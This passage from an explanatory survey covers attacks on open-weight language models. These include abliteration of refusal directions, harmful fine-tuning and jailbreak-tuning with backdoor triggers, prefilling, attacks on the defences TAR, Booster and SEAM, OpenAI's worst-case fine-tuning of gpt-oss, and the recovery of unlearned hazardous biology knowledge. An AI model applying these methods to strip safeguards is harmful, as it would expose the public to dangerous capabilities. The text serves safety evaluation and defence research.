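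Later research found that different kinds of refusal have related but distinct directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to assist with a crime to replying that a question is too vague. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the safety direction still made safety refusals collapse, but the models continued to decline roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

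*Minionese (2026)*, a study of safety in many languages, summarises further findings from 2025 that many different directions can control refusal and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. A single direction doesn't fully explain refusal, but removing it is enough for an attacker who only wants to get rid of safety refusals.

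The two explanations fit together. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply, just before the model produces the opening words that are central to the shallow alignment account.

### A limit on lost ability

These studies used different models, attacks and graders, so their numbers are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on many models. They assume an attacker with full access to the weights, who wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to be useful.

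Let M be the original model, a an attack and s its settings, such as how long the training runs. Write M(a, s) for the model after tampering, H for harmfulness and U for general ability. The test looks for

max H(M(a, s)), over every a and s tried, subject to U(M(a, s)) ≥ 0.9 × U(M).

The limit is relative. A model that scores 45% before the attack may fall to 40.5%, but not to 35%.

H is the StrongREJECT score. A judge model classifies each reply as a refusal or not and rates how specific and convincing it is, and the score combines these results. U is the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including biology, engineering and philosophy. Each question has up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%.

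To save computation, Hossain and colleagues used only 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions. With that many questions, the standard error on a score of 45% is about 2 percentage points, so an attack that narrowly exceeded the limit might have stayed within it on a different selection. MMLU-Pro still seems a fair stand-in for general ability. When a model's score fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

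Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows why the limit is needed. It scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before tampering. When the researchers fine-tuned all its weights and picked the most harmful version regardless of ability, that version scored 18%, not far above guessing. Without the limit, the test would have counted this version as the worst case, because StrongREJECT grades whether an answer is detailed and plausible, not whether it is correct. A model that gets most science and engineering questions wrong is unlikely to be a reliable guide to a dangerous procedure.

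The limit also rules out some attacks a real attacker might accept, so it can only lower the measured maximum. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a drop of 20% instead of 10%, the harmfulness scores rose, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

The 21 models have up to 8 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Some are base models and others were trained further to follow instructions. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

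Six of the nine attacks train the model on harmful examples. Three of these are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which includes a particular jailbreak in the training data so that the model learns to respond to it. The table gives each attack's average score across the models after the search for the best settings.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Trains on requests that set a reason to help against the reason to refuse | 0.84 |
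| Full fine-tuning | Trains every weight on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small set of added weights on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Trains on harmful examples that contain a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Trains on harmful examples in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | Trains on harmful requests with a note about the style of the answer | 0.76 |

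Two more attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text to imitate accidental damage. The last attack, the embedding attack, caused only mild harm in a single setup.

Each of the eight fine-tuning attacks had 40 trials on each of the 21 models, or 6,720 trials in total. Software chose new settings based on the results of earlier trials. Each trial used 1,350 examples and at most 1,024 training steps, which is a small amount of training for anyone who can rent a suitable computer.

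For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 while staying within the ability limit. The most harmful attacks on the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters raised it to between 0.86 and 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, but it scored only 0.02 higher on average than ordinary full fine-tuning, so blocking only that attack would have reduced the worst-case harmfulness very little.

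These scores include any harmfulness a model showed before its weights were changed. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest results in the study, but it had scored 0.64 before its weights were changed, so changing them added 0.26.

Lower harmfulness scores also sometimes reflected weaker ability rather than resistance to tampering. Across the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused at almost the same rate (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower because it wrote worse answers. Training after pretraining left Qwen3 models slightly less harmful after tampering but Llama models slightly more harmful, apparently because the Llama models had become better at giving detailed answers. Developers can't draw a general rule from either result.

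Hossain and colleagues also graded the replies with a second evaluator, a Gemma model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT's scores. It was stricter, giving Llama 3 8B Instruct an average of 0.76 over the malicious attacks instead of 0.85, but the comparisons between model families were largely the same. The 0.74 figure therefore depends on the grader, though the models failed broadly under both graders.

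Training on harmless passages from books also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 for harmfulness after this training. The accidental damage that researchers saw in 2023 was therefore not limited to that year's models.

A smaller test on two larger models gave no sign that larger models are more resistant to these attacks. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, with 30 trials per model, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter models from the same families had scored 0.81 and 0.83, respectively. Under jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. Larger models may score higher partly because they write better answers, which would still be a problem for developers.

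### Training against a simulated attacker

The defences that matter most for open-weight models are those a developer can build into the weights before release. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, does this by rehearsing the attack. At each round of training, it makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for several steps, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then changes the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be safer. If θ stands for the weights, the developer looks for

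min E[S(attack(θ))] + λ K(θ),

where E is an average over simulated attacks, S is a loss that is low when the attacked model prefers refusals, K is a loss that is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between them. Ordinary safety training tries to lower S(θ), the loss of the model as it stands. TAR tries to lower the loss that the model will have after someone has attacked it.

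Booster uses a cheaper rehearsal with a single step. Let h(θ) be the model's loss on harmful examples, which falls as the model gets better at producing them, and let θ′ be the weights after one step of harmful fine-tuning. Booster adds the penalty

λ [h(θ) − h(θ′)]

to the usual training loss. If one harmful step would cut h from 2.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.5λ. If it would only cut h to 1.9, the penalty is 0.1λ. Training should therefore move the weights to a place where harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress. Nothing in the penalty directly measures what happens after hundreds of steps.

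SEAM, which Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, is designed to make the attack damage the model's general abilities. Training on any task calculates a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposing directions, so a step that improves the harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Under TamperBench's rules, an attack that ruined the model in this way would not count.

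### What the defences cost, and where they hold

TAR did best of the five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. After the malicious attacks, it refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so some of its refusals had become more durable.

Even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because 22% of the TAR model's replies didn't give the letter of an answer. The score rose to 24% with a grader that accepted answers in other forms, but Hossain and colleagues conclude that the model had also lost real ability.

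The ability limit may make TAR look stronger than it is. Ten per cent of the TAR model's 18% score is less than 2 percentage points, so it could lose only about ten of the 560 questions, while the undefended model could lose about 25. The search may therefore have rejected attacks on the TAR model that would have stayed well within the limit on the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in most cases using the settings that each defence's creators recommended. The results were no better. Four of the defences, including Booster, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. On the Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores from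 around 40% to between 7% and 9%, but average harmfulness after an attack was at least 0.70.

Some of these failures may not be the defence's fault. CTRL rewrites training data to make it safer, but fine-tuning on the original data lowered MMLU-Pro scores just as much as CTRL did. The team found no benefit from another defence, RSN-Tune, even when they ran its creators' own code. A defence can also fail because its settings suit a different model, so the researchers gave two defences a fairer test.

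They weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the training data, and searched for the settings of Booster and a simplified TAR that resisted it best. Then they searched again for the best attack on the resulting models. With Booster, harmfulness after the weakened attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 for the Llama 3 8B base model. With the simplified TAR, harmfulness fell from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Tuning usually reduced the loss of ability as well. For Booster on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the drop in MMLU-Pro shrank from 14 points to 8.

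Every version of both defences still ended at 0.82 or higher against the full-strength LoRA attack. The weakened attack resembles what happens when a customer hides a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, or when a company trains on data it hasn't checked properly. Booster may be useful in those cases, but someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to dilute the harmful data or stop after 64 steps.

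Claims of durability have been unreliable partly because others try attacks that a defence's creators did not have in mind. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while the best results in outside tests reach only about several hundred steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Xiangyu Qi and co-authors examined the problem in a late 2024 paper on the durability of safeguards for open-weight models, which Hossain and colleagues cite as evidence that poor testing had already led to contested and overturned conclusions.

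### Getting past TAR and SEAM without training

TAR and SEAM prepare a model for fine-tuning, but an attacker may not need to fine-tune it. Kuo and colleagues tried two simpler attacks in May 2026. One was abliteration. The other was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used a judge model to decide whether each answer was harmful. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, they obtained these attack success rates:

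| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model only | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM made the model safer when nobody attacked it, but offered little protection against abliteration. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of requests, abliteration succeeded against it 96% and 93% of the time. TAR resisted abliteration better on BeaverTails. Its results elsewhere are uncertain, because the paper reports 33% in one table and 77% in another for the same attack on HarmBench.

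The high rates also come from making many attempts. Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each 8B model and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful answer, which is as generous as the cumulative success rate for embedding attacks. When they instead used a single version that had worked well on separate requests, it succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, barely more than with no attack. With ten versions, the rates were 70% and 15%. An attacker can therefore get past SEAM with one well-chosen edit, but to get past TAR they at least have to try many edits and pick out the useful answers.

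Prefilling did surprisingly little to the 8B models, given that much of the earlier evidence for shallow alignment came from supplying the start of a reply. In 2024, the researchers supplied growing portions of actual harmful answers, while Kuo and colleagues used one short, generic opening for every request. A prefill written for each request might do more. The generic opening worked better on smaller models, raising the rate against SEAM from 3% to 20% on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Adding abliteration raised it to 80% on that model.

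Kuo and colleagues argue that these attacks work because fine-tuning often removes a model's refusals rather than teaching it anything harmful, so a defence that only makes fine-tuning difficult leaves harmful knowledge from pretraining accessible to other methods. They propose adding abliteration to the attacks used in safety training. This lowered the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%. If SEAM's 73% fell by that much, abliteration would still work on more than half of the requests.

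## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

An attacker gains little from removing a model's refusals if the model can't help with anything dangerous. Before releasing weights, a developer needs to know both whether an attacker could stop the model from refusing and how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it to cause harm. OpenAI investigated both questions before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

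In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They note that developers of other open models had estimated misuse by counting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, although an attacker can change that version. They studied the larger of the two gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so it can run without a data centre.

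### The assumed attacker and the threshold

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars. This attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The attacker is therefore limited more by expertise than by money.

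To simulate an attacker, the team used OpenAI's most effective internal methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. They trained one version of gpt-oss for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and they doubted fine-tuning would change this.

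The team wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields. For biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

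### Refusal and ability in biology

Further training brought the model's refusal rate for unsafe prompts close to 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks.

Ability was harder to measure, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. The other three biology tests in the main comparison measure ability better, because they use mostly harmless questions, which the model seldom refused.

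| Test | What the model must do | Expert score | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
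| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

For ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the expert score is the one that only the top fifth of experts exceeded. For Tacit Knowledge, it is instead the score of the experts' most common answers, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's score.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The claim that the fine-tuned model stayed below o3 is therefore an overall judgement across many tests.

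Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to its use of a browser. So much of what the attacker gained was access to information the model already had or could look up. This is reassuring because it suggests that fine-tuning adds limited new skill, but it also means that an attack using fewer resources might achieve much of the same result.

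### Cybersecurity and repeated attempts

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the score rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In the model card, the fine-tuned version came within 3 percentage points of o3.

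The team also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on each of five simulated computer networks. No model succeeded unaided. The paper suggests that some had limited success with hints, while the model card reports none.

The model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either, because the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, so the team wasn't surprised that training on hacking challenges added little.

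An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how much new chance each attempt brings. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. In an invented case where p is 10%, 12 independent attempts solve 72% of challenges. If α is 0.5, because the model keeps making the same mistakes, 12 attempts solve only 31%.

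The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. This estimate is rough because 367 is far beyond the 12 attempts in the main results. Hundreds of attempts could still be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for weaknesses, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

### What outside reviewers changed

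OpenAI gave an early draft to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

As METR (2025) explains, o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which therefore mattered a great deal for deciding whether a model was High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training more relevant to ProtocolQA, introduced TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures aren't available online, and separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. It declined a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, saying that no other test gave the same information.

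The review had a narrow scope, and nobody asked METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Reviewers commented on the method and results but didn't repeat the fine-tuning, which OpenAI considered too resource-intensive. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account, though METR says this didn't alter its conclusions.

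METR also asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how the fine-tuned model compared with o3, but not how far either was from the threshold.

### The case for releasing the weights

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model hadn't reached High in either field. This is a claim about absolute risk. OpenAI also argued from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as useful to them, releasing another adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can't intervene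 once the weights are public. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but didn't significantly advance what open models could do.

The comparison was in some ways unfair to gpt-oss, because the team fine-tuned it for harm but didn't do the same to the other open models. Those models may have been more capable than their scores showed, which would make the real gap smaller, but a better attack on gpt-oss would make it larger. Both scores are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, so the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real gap.

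The conclusion also depended on timing, because gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance a little earlier. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1 as its main open comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI relied on them when it concluded that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance the field.

This dependence on other releases becomes a serious weakness when many developers reason the same way. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 60, the best open model scores 50, and each new release adds 2 points. Each release looks like a minor change from the one before, yet the fifth reaches 60. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound like this, and Wallace and colleagues agree that developers must also consider absolute risk. A firm absolute threshold would catch the fifth release, but only if the developer sets it correctly and measures the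 model well. Outsiders can't check whether the threshold is set correctly while it is secret.

Comparing an open model with o3 is also a problem because only o3 stays under OpenAI's control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open-weight models should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones. By that reasoning, an open model may not be acceptably safe even if it is only as capable as a closed model that is.

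### Better data, better tools and later methods

A more capable attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was limited and their tools were simple. Their cybersecurity training, for instance, included no newly discovered flaws in real software. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out through further pretraining. They suggest that such pretraining might have helped more than reinforcement learning, since many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge.

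OpenAI also tried having several copies of the model vote on an answer, but this didn't improve the biology scores. In cybersecurity, none of the extra methods added more than four percentage points. These results make an easy, large improvement less likely, but they provide little evidence about what an attacker with much better data could achieve.

METR notes that its review did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. People who couldn't train a model themselves could then misuse the start-up's version. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that a professional team of attackers can remove the safeguards once and share the result with people who have no technical skill. Assessing a threshold that concerns novices therefore requires considering what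 experts might publish.

Attack methods will also improve after a release, while the weights remain available. OpenAI's results show what its own team could do in mid-2025, not what later techniques could do. The marginal argument partly addresses this problem, because an attacker with new techniques would probably apply them to a newer and stronger open model. If so, the old release adds little to the danger, though the total danger has still grown. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and that developers will need new ways to release weights safely.

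### What other developers have reported

Despite these limits, OpenAI published far more about tampering than its competitors. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss with published results from adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Their review covered only language models released up to October 2025.

Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tests, developers may overlook dangerous capabilities or be tempted to add superficial safeguards that score well. OpenAI measured what tampering could do to gpt-oss but didn't report training the model to withstand it.

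### What the 2026 framework asks of developers

Tse and colleagues wrote their nonbinding framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They want developers to treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing frontier weights, and to give auditors full access to the weights and internal activations. They also want developers to consider other changes users might make, including pruning, merging models and editing weights, which is a wider range of tampering than OpenAI tested.

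They describe simulated tampering as a way to get tighter upper bounds on what attackers could extract. But a simulated attack gives only a lower bound, which may still be well above what ordinary prompts reveal.

The framework also covers marginal risk. Developers should compare a model with existing tools, repeat the relevant tests after any material change to its training, design, tools or form of release, and periodically review whether small increases have added up. They then place the model in one of three zones:

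- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for harm, so the developer can release the weights in full.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access limited to approved researchers.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, so the developer suspends or postpones the release.

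If a model is found to be in the red zone after its release, only hosting platforms and the rest of society can respond.

Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for models well below them. This has the same weakness as the marginal argument, because as closed models improve, an open model can fall further behind them and still be capable enough to cause serious harm. The framework also bases the choice of zone on an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and society's defences, so two developers could reasonably place the same model in different zones.

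Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, as an example of a staged release. Approved security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues don't say whether anyone tried to fine-tune the model for harm.

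## Hazardous biology knowledge unlearned from Llama 3 and recovered

Much of what OpenAI's simulated attacker gained in biology was access to knowledge that gpt-oss already had. A developer might therefore try to remove dangerous knowledge before releasing a model's weights, so that an attacker who removed the refusals would gain little. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. They used eight methods to make the model unlearn hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover it with 11 attacks.

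Six of the methods cut the model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 70% to about 30% or less (guessing would give 25%) and left most of its other abilities intact. A short run of fine-tuning restored most of the lost score.

### A test built from nearby knowledge

The test came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues created to measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions with four options each, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Creating the benchmark cost over $200,000. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions, but the public dataset has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273.

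Publishing test questions about the most dangerous information would spread it. Li and colleagues therefore removed sensitive material and wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is one component of it. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. That inference fails if the knowledge is still in the model but harder to retrieve. A high score is less informative, because a model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

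Li and colleagues mainly had closed models in mind. A provider would unlearn the dangerous material before offering the model to the public, and might keep the original for approved researchers. They found that their unlearning method withstood some attacks but that fine-tuning could easily disable it. Che and colleagues therefore tested most of these methods against a stronger attacker than the original designers had claimed they could stop, though developers of open-weight models have to expect such an attacker.

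### Three ways to unlearn

Gradient difference trains a model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. If θ stands for the weights, it looks for

min L_retain(θ) − β L_forget(θ),

where each L is the usual loss for predicting text and β sets the balance. The trouble is that L_forget has no upper limit. If the model gives the next word of a forbidden text a probability of 1 in 100, the loss on that word is 4.6, and at one in a million it is 13.8. Training can go on improving the objective in this way long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the weights it changes also serve other purposes.

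In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) blame unbounded losses of this kind for much of the damage that unlearning does to a model's coherence. They add that a fixed β can't adapt when the retain set becomes harder to preserve partway through training. Their method stops training against a word once the model is sufficiently unsure of it.

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, works on activations instead of predictions. The developer picks a random vector u at the start and keeps it fixed. Training then moves the activations for forget-set text towards a multiple of u, while holding the activations for retain-set text where they were in the original model. In symbols, it looks for

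min a E‖h(x) − c u‖² + b E‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²,

where x is text from the forget set, y is text from the retain set, h and h₀ are the activations of the new and original models at a chosen layer, c sets the length of the target, and a and b weight the two goals. E means an average over the texts.

After this training, the later layers receive much the same vector for any question about dangerous biology, so they have little information to answer from. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as flooding the network with noise that hides the knowledge. It also proves that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be unrelated to any given concept. For Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the paper's bound implies that the cosine similarity between a random vector and a given concept would exceed 0.1 in absolute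 value fewer than three times in a billion.

The target doesn't have to be random. When Dang and colleagues steered Zephyr 7B, a 2023 model, towards a direction associated with truthful answers, its WMDP score still fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, and its accuracy on one test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. These results are easier to explain if the method diverts the model's processing of a topic than if it erases the facts.

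Representation rerouting applies the circuit-breaker method to a subject instead of to harmful requests. It trains the model so that its activations for forget-set text are perpendicular to the original ones. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 4) might become (4, −3), which has no component in the old direction. Unlike RMU, rerouting does not require all of these activations to move to the same place.

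Gradient difference measures the model's predictions and the other two objectives measure its activations, all while nobody is attacking the model. None of the three measures whether the information has gone from the weights.

### Scoring the unlearned models

Che and colleagues saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during training with each of eight methods, which gave them 64. They added a public model made with TAR, the defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, for a total of 65.

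To compare the methods, they calculated an unlearning score. Let W be a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U its utility, M the original model and M′ the unlearned one. Then

score = {[W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]} / [W(M) − W(chance)].

A model scores 1 if it does no better than chance on WMDP-Bio and has lost no utility, and the original model scores 0. Half of U comes from MT-Bench, which grades longer answers and so also reflects fluency. MMLU and AGIEval, two sets of multiple-choice questions, contribute a quarter each.

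The original model had an MMLU score of 0.64, an AGIEval score of 0.41 and an MT-Bench score of 0.78, so its utility was 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525. After RMU the three scores were 0.59, 0.42 and 0.68, which gives 0.5925. WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26, and chance is 0.25. RMU's score is therefore

[(0.70 − 0.26) − (0.6525 − 0.5925)] / (0.70 − 0.25) = (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45 = 0.84.

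The table shows the version with the highest unlearning score for each method. The last three columns give accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Method | What it does to hazardous text | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations away from their old direction | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
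| ELM | Trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | Projects activations so as to harm performance on the subject | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | Moves activations towards a random vector | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations resemble random noise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Adds disturbed activations to RMU's training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
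| Gradient difference | Makes the text unlikely | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| TAR | Rehearses fine-tuning attacks | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Gradient difference and TAR suppressed the knowledge about as well as the other methods, but they badly damaged the model's writing. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.13 with gradient difference and to 0.12 with TAR.

The unlearning score does not account for attacks. Representation rerouting had the highest score, 0.96, which is close to the theoretical best, but tampering raised the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy back to 0.66.

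### Most of the knowledge back within 16 steps

Five of the attacks added text to the questions. The other six changed the model's embeddings or inner activations, pruned its weights, or fine-tuned it in one of three ways. Che and colleagues made every attack universal so that none could force out the right answer to each question separately.

The prompt attacks recovered little. They raised the rerouted model's score by 2 points and that of the ELM model, the least resistant, by 14. The best prompt attack also raised the original model's score from 0.70 to 0.75, so a gain of a few points may come from a better prompt rather than recovered knowledge.

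Tampering recovered far more of the knowledge. RMU resisted it best among the methods that kept the model useful, but the RMU model still regained 31 of the 44 points it had lost. The ELM model returned to the original model's level.

Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and that it recovered more than 30 points from every method that had preserved utility. The exact budget is uncertain, because their appendix lists four fine-tuning attacks with 25 or 50 steps and 400 examples, but it is small either way. A single training step on text from the retain set, which contains biology papers without hazardous content, gained over 25 points on six of the eight methods.

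These attacks also took much less searching than the prompt attacks. Two of the prompt attacks ran the model thousands of times to find a good string, while the shortest fine-tuning attack needed only one forward and one backward pass on a batch of text. These counts aren't an exact measure of computation, since the texts differed in length.

TAR was the exception, with tampering raising its accuracy by only 8 points in the main results, although Che and colleagues also write that one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised it by more than 10. They call its robustness unremarkable because the model did so poorly on ordinary tasks. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance when TAR was used to protect refusals.

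### Predicting one attack from another

Che and colleagues ran every attack on every model, which let them check whether a model that resists one attack tends to resist the others. They tabulated the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy for each of 65 models under each of 11 attacks, and gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores.

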